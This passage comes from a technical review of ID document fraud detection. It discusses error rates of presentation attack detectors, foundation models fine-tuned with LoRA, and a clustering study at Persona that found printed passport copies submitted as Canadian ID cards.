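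Results on artificial passports were much worse. The benchmark website Wizwand lists the EERs of Zeng and colleagues' model as 9.66% on the Portuguese set, 16.15% on the Spanish and 24.46% on the Polish. Zeng and colleagues question whether such datasets reflect real conditions. They may be right, since training on photographs of official cards doesn't prepare a detector to accept computer-generated documents as genuine. Another possible explanation is that the model does badly on documents from countries missing from its training data. Testing it on official passports from Poland, Portugal and Spain would separate the two explanations.

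Other studies also find that untrained multimodal models do badly. *Multimodal Models Meet Presentation Attack Detection on ID Documents* (Villanueva, 2026) combined image features with information such as the document's type, issuer and date, but the models still struggled to detect attacks. The larger commercial models that Das and colleagues tested did better, with EERs as low as 13.77%. However, their test used different fakes, some of which may have contained malformed text, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from model size.

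Lorenz (2026) compared 32 foundation models on face checks. When asked about a picture without further training, the models performed near chance. After fewer than 1% of their weights were trained with LoRA, the average of APCER and BPCER was below 2% in most tests on the same dataset, but substantially higher on other datasets. Lorenz concludes that LoRA mainly refines the decision boundary for the data it is trained on, and that the choice of model and training data matters more. Low errors after training on Chilean cards could likewise be specific to that collection.

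### Finding unknown fraud by clustering

All the detectors described so far judge one document at a time. A company that receives many documents can also look for groups of suspiciously similar ones. Li, Ren and colleagues did this at Persona, a US identity verification firm, in *Layout-Aware Representation Learning for Open-Set ID Fraud Discovery* (2026).

Their model learns to recognise document layouts and receives no labels for genuine and fake. They first hid 60% of each US document picture and trained DINOv3 to reconstruct it. They then trained the model on 15,000 labelled US documents so that those with the same layout had similar embeddings. The second stage minimised

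loss = ArcFace + supervised contrastive + 0.003 × centre

ArcFace separates layouts by a fixed margin, much as AdaFace separates classes in FakeIDet2. The contrastive part pulls pictures of the same layout together and pushes pictures of different layouts apart, and the centre part penalises each picture's distance from its layout's average.

To see whether this worked on Canadian documents, Li and colleagues measured how clearly the layouts separated. For each picture, the silhouette score is

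*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to pictures with the same layout and *b* is the average distance to those with the nearest other layout. A score near 1 means that the layouts are well separated, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The average was 0.123 for the original DINOv3, 0.132 after reconstruction training and 0.311 after both stages. Training on layouts without the reconstruction stage gave 0.303, so nearly all the improvement came from the labelled US documents.

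A small classifier on top of the embeddings identified 19 Canadian layouts with 99.83% accuracy, compared with 99.32% for the original DINOv3. But the classifier was trained on 80% of the Canadian pictures, so only the embedding model was new to Canadian cards. Identifying a layout is also much easier than judging whether a card is genuine.

For the fraud search, Li and colleagues grouped the embeddings of 20,448 Canadian documents, then split, merged and cleaned the groups over several rounds of review. Three dense clusters lay far from the main genuine layouts. Investigators found that these clusters contained printed copies of passports that people had submitted as identity cards, with a different passport design in each cluster. Persona's existing systems had caught only 54 of the 276 confirmed cases in these clusters.

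Li and colleagues needed no labelled Canadian fakes, and an investigator can judge a cluster from a few of its pictures. But the 222 additional cases do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many other fakes were among the 20,448 documents, and Li and colleagues do not report how many genuine documents the investigators had to examine.

These fakes were also relatively easy for the method to detect, because a passport page looks very different from a Canadian identity card. A good printed copy of the correct card could fall in the same cluster as the genuine cards, and the training may make this more likely. Li and colleagues randomly blurred and recoloured the training pictures to imitate differences in lighting, printing and cameras, which makes the model less sensitive to some of the traces a copy leaves.

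The pictures farthest from the centre of each ordinary cluster did include some fakes, such as screens with visible moiré and documents printed on paper. They also included blurred and badly lit photographs. Automatically rejecting all such outliers would turn away honest customers with poor pictures, so the method works better for choosing documents for human review.

Investigators can also start with one confirmed fake and search for the documents most similar to it. Li and colleagues say that this search found related fakes that shared no device or account information with the first, but they don't say how many. Once confirmed, these fakes could be used as labelled examples for a detector like PADCore, which can add a new attack quickly. The search depends on forgers reusing the same template or equipment, since a single careful forgery would have no related fakes to find.
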